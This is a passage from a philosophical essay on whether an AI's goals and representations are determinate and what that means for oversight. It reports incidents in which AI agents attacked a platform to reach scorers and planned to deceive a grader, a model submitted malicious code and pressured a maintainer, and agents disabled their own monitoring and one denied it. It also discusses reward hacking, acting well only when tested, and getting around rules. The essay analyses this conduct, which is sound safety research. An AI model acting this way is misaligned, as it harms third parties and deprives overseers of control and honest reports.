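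Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a 2019 forum post, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from discovering laws of nature. A complete list of events, plus the "law" that whatever is on the list happens, also reproduces all the data. This is a fair challenge to the unproved part of the argument. If desires and biases really produce a person's behaviour, the shortest description of it may well mention them. The sensible explanation would then be slightly simpler than the absurd ones, though the reversed explanation would be only a couple of minus signs longer.

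The theorem concerns only behaviour, but engineers can also look inside a network. If they found a stored table of moves, they could fairly say that the network has no goal. They couldn't fairly say this if they found one part that assigns values to outcomes and another that picks the outcome with the highest value. Even then, they couldn't rule out the reversed explanation, because they could relabel the high values as low and say that the second part picks the lowest. We reject that description because a goal, as we use the word, is something an agent tends to bring about when it can. This is a normative assumption too, but it would be hard to talk about goals without it.

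### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a version of the collar case for goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents did much better if the coin had been somewhere else in even a small share of their training levels.

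Before the test, both "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted everything the agent had done. But the weights already determined what it would do if the coin moved. If having a goal means being disposed to bring something about in varied circumstances, reaching the coin wasn't the agent's goal even in training, and the test only revealed this. Further tests could narrow down what the goal was. For example, researchers could flip a level so that it ends on the left and see whether the agent goes right or heads for the end.

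Someone could still say that the agent wanted the coin all along but was bad at noticing where it was. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since a different reward function with a different planner gives the same behaviour. Training kept the agent's habits because they led it to coins, so a teleosemanticist might even prefer this description and say that the agent malfunctions when it runs past one. Both descriptions can be right if one concerns what the agent was trained for and the other concerns what it is disposed to do, which is what we need to know to predict where it will run next.

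Some of the indeterminacy may remain after every test. The weights still determine how the agent moves on a level that loops back on itself, with no coin and no end. But "go right", "reach the end" and "get away from the start" were never separate aims for such a level, and the agent's movements there may not fit any one of them better than the others.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score for how well a goal fits an agent's behaviour. The score is how much better we can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal, to some degree, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose an agent can see which of two doors has a coin behind it, and chooses that door 90% of the time. Random choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent's choices have an entropy of 0.47 bits once we know where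 the coin is, so the score is 0.53 bits. The score would be 0 if the agent chose the coin's door half the time, and 1 bit if it always did.

An agent that always chose the other door would also score 1, because avoiding the coin is just as predictable. So the measure can't distinguish a goal from its opposite unless we assume that agents try to get what they want. It also depends on which situations we include. On the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" get the same score, and only levels with the coin elsewhere can tell them apart.

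In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested each model on the parts of a task, used the results to predict how well it should do on the whole task, and compared that prediction with how well it did. Most of the models did worse than predicted. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the method is useful because it distinguishes failures caused by a lack of ability from other failures. This distinction depends on the assumption that a model uses its full ability on the parts.

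### Recovering what training rewarded

Another approach is to study the reward signal. When developers train a language model to give better answers, the reward often comes from a second model, and nobody may know exactly what that second model favours. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe what it favours in plain language. They compare the answers a model gave at successive stages of training, and another language model proposes objectives that might explain the changes, such as conciseness. They keep the objective that best accounts for the part of the reward still unexplained, provided that evaluator models can apply its description consistently and that scores on it follow a regular trend during training. They then repeat the process to find further objectives.

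For several open-source reward models, the resulting weighted lists of objectives captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, the method also revealed an unintended incentive that made the model more willing to discuss illegal acts. This helps developers, who could otherwise check only for objectives they had already thought of.

More than one list of objectives can predict the reward equally well. If conciseness and plain wording always get the same score, a weight of 0.6 on conciseness predicts the reward exactly as well as a weight of 0.3 on each. Even a perfect description of the reward wouldn't establish what the model is aiming at. In CoinRun, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin learned to run to the end of the level.

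### Goals and triggers

So far, "goal" has described an agent's behaviour as a whole. An agent might also have an internal state that represents its goal. Philosophers call a state *directive* if it shapes what a system does instead of carrying information about the world. But shaping behaviour isn't enough to make something a representation, since a doorstop shapes what a door does without representing an instruction to stop.

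Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a way to tell directive representations from mere triggers. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires and a muscle contracts, we don't need to say that the firing represents the command "contract", because we can explain everything it does by treating it as a simple cause. A state in the part of the brain that prepares movements is different if it can produce a grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions and on objects of different shapes. Saying that this state represents grasping helps to explain how the animal grasps things in all these conditions. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours and its contribution is specific to that outcome, so that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome.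 States that keep an animal balanced don't meet the second condition for throwing, so they don't represent throwing even though they help the animal to throw.

By this standard, a state in the CoinRun agent that always makes it press "right" is only a trigger, but one that gets it to the end of the level by running, jumping or climbing, as the obstacles require, could represent reaching the end. To find out whether the agent has such a state, researchers would have to change candidate states and see whether the agent then heads somewhere else by whatever route is open.

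Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did something close to this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their agent had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing these channels' activations, they could partly control where the agent went, even though reaching a new place meant taking different turns. This is good evidence of a goal representation in Ward's sense, but the agent also had other, context-dependent goals, such as heading for a particular corner.

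Ward's test checks whether a state is a directive representation, but it doesn't fully determine what the state represents. Outcomes can be more or less abstract, and when the coin is at the end of the level, a state that gets an agent to the coin by many routes also gets it to the end of the level.

### Whose goal is it?

With a language model, we also have to decide whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it simulates. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises Marks, Lindsey and Olah's *persona selection model*, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the goals we find are the Assistant's, and we can describe them in roughly human terms. On the rival "Shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the underlying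 model is an agent that merely acts the part of the Assistant. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, Marks and his co-authors treat this as an extreme hypothesis and suggest that such an agent's goals might be "alien or inscrutable".

The two views make different predictions. If a goal belongs to the Assistant, it should weaken or disappear when the model writes as a pirate or continues a flat-earther's speech, whereas we should find signs of the underlying model's goals whichever character it plays. A goal that appeared in only some characters would not fit either view very well, and it might then be a mistake to look for a single thing that the goal belongs to.

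An agent with tools adds a third candidate. Shea (2026) says in *Representation and Agency* that engineers who build agents must provide for unity of purpose as well as coherent representations, through design or training. Sometimes they do so outside the network. Suppose a coding agent rereads a file of instructions after every step and would pursue a different task if someone changed the file. The file then meets Ward's conditions for a directive representation, since it can bring about the same outcome through many different actions. But this aim belongs to the whole system of model, file and tools, and the model alone would soon stop pursuing it.

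### Seven hundred agents and their reasons

These questions became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for investigators to establish the "motives" behind such incidents and how training had produced those motives.

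METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive. Investigators read the messages agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, roughly 700 of which had joined the attack. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 of those 700 gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

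| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or gain access to the scoring program | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

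About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records, though METR warns that these motives were often hard to separate. An agent might look for records of earlier attempts because they contained a solution or because they showed how the scorer worked.

We can't explain what the agents did without knowing what they believed. They had found a way to work out the correct answers and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing the tasks, and wrongly believed that a grader would examine records of their actions and fail anyone who had got the answer by an unintended route. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive a grader that OpenAI wasn't using. Someone who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, might have concluded that they didn't care about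 their scores.

Their reasoning also gives some evidence of concern for one another. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that might end their own attempts. One agent with much of its budget left agreed to such an experiment, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already ruined its chance of passing, so it seemed to be giving up little. An agent that cares about the others might do this, but so might one that has given up on its own score and does what the group asks. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour without any general concern for their peers.

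Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking.

A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, puts much of the blame on the tasks. The agents had been told to hack, and around 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be hacked in the required way. METR agrees that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they accepted one they had recognised as illegitimate. Explaining that would require knowing how training had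 led them to weigh scores against limits, which was outside the investigation's scope.

The evidence has other weaknesses. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis. That model had played a small part in the attack, and its analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced the agents, just as Claude's explanation of its sum left out the method it had used. Above all, about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model to which OpenAI has since restricted access, so nobody outside the company could change the circumstances and see whether the model would still attack. In CoinRun, researchers could distinguish one goal from another by moving the coin. Without a similar test, the evidence may leave the agents' motives underdetermined even if there is a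 fact about them.

### Replays and denials

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. One charitable explanation is that the model thought the project was part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute reran the incident, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes.

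This counts against the charitable explanation, though the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. The two remaining explanations are that the model might take the harm into account but give it too little weight, or that it might not use what it knows about harm when it is absorbed in a task. We could try to tell them apart by looking for a representation of harm inside the model during an attack and testing whether it affects the choice. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), but that description fits both.

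The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may be less willing to attack, or they may be better at recognising tests and behave well mainly when they think someone is watching. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the signs of a test while keeping the opportunity to attack the same.

In October 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of case, in which its agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were aiming to finish their work and removed whatever was in the way. The rival explanation is that they were aiming to escape oversight.

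Both explanations predict that an agent will weaken monitoring that blocks its task. Their predictions differ when the monitoring doesn't block the task, because an agent that only wants to finish should then leave the monitoring alone. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done. It may have lied to escape oversight or because it expected an honest answer to delay its work, or it may have been wrong about its own actions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. On the published evidence, a benign motive is a hypothesis that needs testing.

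### How far does trained character reach?

If post-training gives a model a character with settled aims, those aims should guide its behaviour in situations unlike the ones in training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then gave it fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave itself. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

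When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test scores improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. The model could do well on the test by learning something about that kind of case, much as a CoinRun agent can do well by learning to go to a particular place if the coin is always there in training. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, so the success of training on advice is better evidence that the model had acquired a more general aim.

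But success of this kind seems uncommon. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to count against the persona selection model, if the model claims that training selects one character who then acts consistently everywhere. A defender could reply that the model still has the Assistant character, but that some contexts bring out another one. To support this reply, the defender would need a way to identify which character is acting that doesn't rely on whether the model behaves well.

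Suppose a model is always honest with users but deceives graders whenever it can. We could say that it values honesty but fails to act on that value with graders, or that it values honesty only towards users. If researchers found one internal state that promoted honesty in both settings, and another that overrode it when a grader was present, the first description would be better. If they found only separate habits for the two settings, there would be facts about how the model treats users and how it treats graders, but perhaps no further fact about whether it values honesty.

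## How much determinacy does alignment need?

Suppose there are facts about how a model treats users and how it treats graders, but no further fact about whether it values honesty. Its developers can still use those facts to decide whom it may deal with unsupervised, so they lose little by leaving open whether it values honesty. Which other questions they can leave open depends on why they attribute content to the model.

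### Uses of an attribution

People who want to predict what a system will do in new situations must distinguish attributions that lead to different predictions. "Reach the coin" and "go right" lead to different predictions as soon as someone moves the coin. "Dog" and "undetached dog part" always lead to the same ones, so engineers who want to predict when the collar unit will be active can ignore Quine's distinction between them. The delivery robot's two reward functions are an intermediate case, because they lead to the same predictions only as long as the robot plans perfectly. Its owners can leave the choice between them open until someone gives it less time to plan.

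People often use chatbots to learn about the world, which may not require the chatbots to have any determinate content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a language model's outputs are meaningless, but accept that people can get true beliefs from them. Someone who reads "Rain is likely this afternoon" and takes an umbrella only needs the model to tend to produce such sentences when rain is likely.

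To detect deception, overseers have to tell a lie from a mistake, because a mistaken chatbot needs better information and a lying one needs a different incentive. They must also tell a probe that detects truth from one that detects what people think. They don't need to settle whether the chatbot's states should be called beliefs, or whether it has one direction for truth or several, provided that their monitor covers all of them. Such coverage is hard to ensure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature with a harmless-sounding label can still contribute to deception. They advise researchers who find no deception circuit to report which part of the model they searched, rather than conclude that the model has none.

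Editing and steering a model depend more on knowing what causes its behaviour than on knowing what it represents. Two explanations can predict the same normal behaviour but different results when someone removes a circuit, as the conflicting circuits in GPT-2 showed. If an engineer deletes the wrong circuit, or only one of two, a backup may take over. Steering, which usually means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, can also fail. Barez and colleagues point out that an adjustment that reduces toxic language on a test set may do nothing about new slang or other languages, and that no error message appears when it stops working.

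If adding a direction makes a model more cautious wherever people use it, engineers can leave open whether the direction represents danger or uncertainty. But the two interpretations lead us to expect different results for a harmless question with an uncertain answer, such as who will win a football match. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for networks should, among other things, let us predict the effects of interventions.

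When developers specify what a model should value, their words can also be interpreted in different ways. "Be honest" could cover only statements to users, or also statements to graders and other agents. Developers can't learn which to choose by looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues write that understanding the circuits behind refusals helps with auditing but doesn't show what the model should value. Specifying values requires more precision than prediction does, because the specification also has to cover cases developers haven't foreseen. They can leave an ambiguity unresolved only if they would be happy with either interpretation.

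People also attribute beliefs and goals to assign responsibility. If an agent deletes a customer's records, it matters whether the user asked for this, whether training gave the agent a habit of deleting whatever slowed it down, or whether an attacker planted the instruction in a file. It may not matter whether the agent wanted to harm the customer or was indifferent, because neither would excuse a company that had seen it delete records before. Blaming the agent itself would require far more, including a good reason to think it has intentions.

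### Situations that separate two attributions

These uses suggest a test for whether a difference between two attributions matters. It matters if the system could reach a situation where it would act differently depending on which attribution was true, in a way somebody cares about. Such situations include ones the system might bring about itself and changes engineers might make to it, but not sums too long for any computer. Researchers could therefore meet this standard much more easily than the one behind Arvan's argument in Scientific American, which would require them to rule out every alternative.

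The difference between two possible goals can matter in one setting and not in another, even if the system's weights stay the same. Suppose a chess program can only send moves to a board. "Win the game" and "make the screen show a win" then lead to the same moves. If someone connects the program to the computer that controls the screen, it could achieve the second goal without the first by changing the display.

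Responsibility is a partial exception, because it can depend on history alone. The lucky XOR network and the selected one behave identically in every situation, but only the selected one was made for a purpose. A buyer who complains that a product is defective relies on what it was made to do, so a court might treat two such systems differently.

### Three jobs in a hundred

A company is considering an agent that repairs faults in its software. Automatic checks determine whether each repair is acceptable. The agent's record fits both the hypothesis that it aims to repair the fault and the hypothesis that it aims only to pass the checks. In 97% of the jobs the company expects, the only way to pass is to repair the fault. In the other 3%, the checks have a gap, and an agent that aims only to pass will exploit it.

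The company expects 10,000 jobs a year. Each job saves it $20, and each false repair costs it $1,000. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent aims only to pass. If so, there will be 300 false repairs, which will cost the company $300,000, while the jobs will save it $200,000.

| Company's choice | Agent aims to repair (80%) | Agent aims to pass (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
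| Use the agent | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | +$140,000 |
| Don't use it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test it, and use it only if it aims to repair | +$200,000 | $0 | +$160,000, less the cost of the test |

A perfect test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $20,000. Fifty ordinary jobs are a poor test, because there is a 22% chance that none of them has a gap. One job with a deliberate gap would immediately show which hypothesis is right, unless the agent recognised the test. If an agent that aims only to pass would recognise the test half the time, and behave well when it did, the expected result falls to $150,000 and the test is worth half as much.

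In general, let N be the number of jobs, b the saving on each, c the cost of a false repair, d the share of jobs on which the hypotheses diverge, and q the probability of the worse hypothesis. If the company would otherwise use the agent, a perfect test is worth

qN(dc − b),

as long as this is positive. If a false repair cost only $500, dc would be $15, which is less than the $20 saved on each job. The company would then use the agent whichever hypothesis was true, and the test would have no value for that decision.

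Now suppose that the candidate goals and their probabilities stay the same, but a more capable version of the agent finds gaps that the old one missed, so the hypotheses diverge on 12% of jobs. An agent that aims only to pass would now produce 1,200 false repairs and cost the company $1,000,000 overall. Using the agent untested would lose an expected $40,000, so the company should test it first or not use it at all. A perfect test is worth $160,000.

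The share of diverging situations can also be misleading by itself. If one job in 10,000 let the agent switch off the company's monitoring, at a cost of $10 million, the share would rise only from 3% to 3.01%, but the expected yearly loss from a bad agent would rise from $300,000 to $10.3 million. The company could also reduce the share by improving its checks, without learning anything more about what the agent is aiming at.

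### Near enough, or not?

The company had only two hypotheses to consider, but a model's real motives might not match any human concept exactly. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that such a model could still be safe. He imagines two AIs that behave honestly in training without faking it. One is motivated by honesty, the other by "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some cases. The second AI is just as safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, we could trust two people who disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest.

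Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that human value is "fragile", meaning that the best possible world according to slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless according to ours. This would be a serious problem if an AI were free to shape the whole future. But Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and reject certain options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photos, which image classifiers do quite reliably, even though some altered images fool them but not us. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much more exact concept of a cat.

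The essay is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods produce strange drives which only happen to lead to good behaviour in training. They expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have so many more options. The principle behind this, called "extremal Goodhart", is that two measures can agree well among ordinary options but diverge at the extreme. For example, people may generally prefer the sweeter of two desserts, but few would want a bowl of sugar, the sweetest possible dessert.

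Carlsmith replies that a rule against lying works more like a filter than a target. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could do. A commenter on the essay doubts that training will produce filters this robust. In the commenter's view, an AI with a hard task would naturally see an operator who might stop it as an obstacle, and its prohibitions might be only an outer shell around a system that aims at results. Carlsmith himself discusses the danger that such an AI will find the "nearest unblocked neighbor", a route that is almost as bad as the forbidden one but doesn't count as forbidden.

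How bad this is depends on how many plans the AI considers. Suppose two agents use the same concept, schmonesty, which rules out 97% of dishonest plans. An agent that thinks of one dishonest plan will probably reject it. If the failures are independent, an agent that thinks of 100 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it will accept (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that small errors in a concept are bad if we rely on it to restrain the pursuit of some other result. He thinks instruction-following may be different. If an AI pursues a result only because someone told it to, then failing to understand the instructions should also weaken that pursuit, making the AI less useful but not dangerous. This seems plausible if the AI stops understanding the instructions altogether, but it is less reassuring if the AI understands "make money" and is slightly wrong about "without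 deceiving anyone".

Carlsmith is right that an imperfect match doesn't by itself imply disaster. His opponents would have to show that a slightly different criterion that produces the same behaviour in training will probably lead the agent to seek power dangerously elsewhere. He says he hasn't seen an argument for this. The calculation about 100 plans suggests how such an argument might go, but both of its assumptions are questionable. The failures may be concentrated in a few kinds of plan that engineers could find and fix, and an agent that cares about schmonesty may not look for dishonest plans.

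Approximate alignment is therefore more likely to be good enough for an agent with few dangerous options than for one that can search widely for ways around its own rules. Carlsmith's optimism likewise applies mainly to AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help make their successors safe. He grants that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict, and thinks relying on such motives in smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous.

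### Content with no human translation

Schmonesty is at least close to a concept we have. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a single factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. There may be no human word or phrase for what these have in common.

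The factor could still be a determinate content. If so, there would be a fact about whether the next flock has it, and the system could be wrong about that flock. If the content were indeterminate, there would be no such fact to discover, even for someone who could think in the system's terms.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for untranslatable states in language models, which they call "xeno-representations". In one of their hypothetical examples, a feature is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly fits these cases, but the model might be tracking something more specific.

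Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that untranslatable properties could exist. They count any set of a network's internal states as a property, so a network with N possible states has 2^N properties. Even ten units that can only be on or off have 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties, far more than anyone could describe one by one. But nearly all of these are arbitrary sets that no network would ever use. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that whether trained models use any untranslatable properties is an empirical question.

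To find candidates, researchers would look for a state that they can locate reliably and that affects behaviour, but for which attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable results. This wouldn't distinguish untranslatable content from indeterminate content, because the collar unit also has a definite location and effects, and people disagree about what it represents. Researchers would need some further reason to think that the state has one standard of correctness, for example that later layers succeed exactly when some unfamiliar condition holds.

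In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture the opposite, that when a network learns an algorithm that works on new inputs, people can understand that algorithm. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The long list of familiar concepts that researchers have found in models isn't evidence for it either, since, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, most methods start from a human concept and look for it.

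Research on communication between AI systems gives some reason to doubt the principle. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who started with agents that could communicate in a human language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents' messages drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. Such messages might still have good translations, but overseers could no longer rely on their ordinary meaning.

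### What overseers could do

If it is indeterminate what a network's state represents, more research won't settle the question, but training the network further may. In the vault case, engineers could add training videos in which the thief's picture of the diamond falls over, and then look for a state that tracks the diamond itself. Until they find one, they should plan for the more dangerous interpretation.

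If a content is determinate but untranslatable, the main risk is that monitors will miss it. Developers check for dangers they can name, such as deception and power-seeking, but a model could have a state that affects its actions and fits none of these categories. Pierucci and colleagues recommend that researchers find such states and track their effects before anyone can say what they mean. This would help, but a good label also lets researchers predict what a state might do in untested situations. Without one, they have to find the important situations by trial and error, which makes testing harder for anyone in the software company's position.

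Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with untranslatable contents. *Bridging* means finding a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. "I am in pain" reports pain instead of expressing it, so it differs in meaning from "ouch", but someone who treated every "ouch" as such a report would understand a good deal. *Integration* means learning to use the alien content ourselves, for example by introducing a word for whatever the system is tracking. A word defined only as "whatever the system is tracking" is of little use for oversight, because nobody could use it to show that the system had made a mistake. People would do better to learn the category from examples, as birdwatchers learn to tell similar species apart, so that they could judge new cases themselves.

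How well these methods work depends on how different the system's content is from ours. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three possibilities. A system might have strange predicates like "grue", which Eklund doesn't consider truly alien because they are still predicates. Its sentences might be built from kinds of parts that human languages lack, rather than from names and predicates. Or it might have no sentences that are true or false at all, only something like instructions for updating probabilities. In that case, a thought log couldn't accurately list what the system believes, though it might list the nearest human beliefs to help us understand it.

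A translation doesn't guarantee safety either. Carlsmith notes that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have a human concept of what it wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave reasons that anyone could understand.

### Are human meanings a fair standard?

Quine and Kripke first made their arguments about people, so it would be odd to demand that a model's concept of honesty be more determinate than ours. Suppose an agent tells a customer "I have checked your account" when another copy of the same model checked it. Bob thinks this is honest, because the copies are the same model. Sally thinks it isn't honest. Our concept of honesty developed among people, who can't be copied, and their past use of the word might not settle who is right.

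Carlsmith's next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes philosophy as central to how we decide to extend our concepts to new contexts. On this view, Bob and Sally have to make a decision as well as find a fact. A model could agree with either of them without misunderstanding honesty, but not if it thought it could honestly tell the customer that the account was fine when no copy had looked at it. So it seems fair to require a model to agree with people where they agree with each other, and to stay within the range of their views where they don't.

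However, meeting this standard for what a model means doesn't settle how far we should trust it. Carlsmith says that the usual arguments for the fragility of value would also apply to small differences between people, and we don't let Bob or Sally optimise the world without supervision. A model may also make the same choice in millions of conversations, where Bob would make it once. Its developers can therefore reasonably ask for more precision than ordinary usage provides. They could decide that an agent must say "another copy checked your account", and train it to do so.
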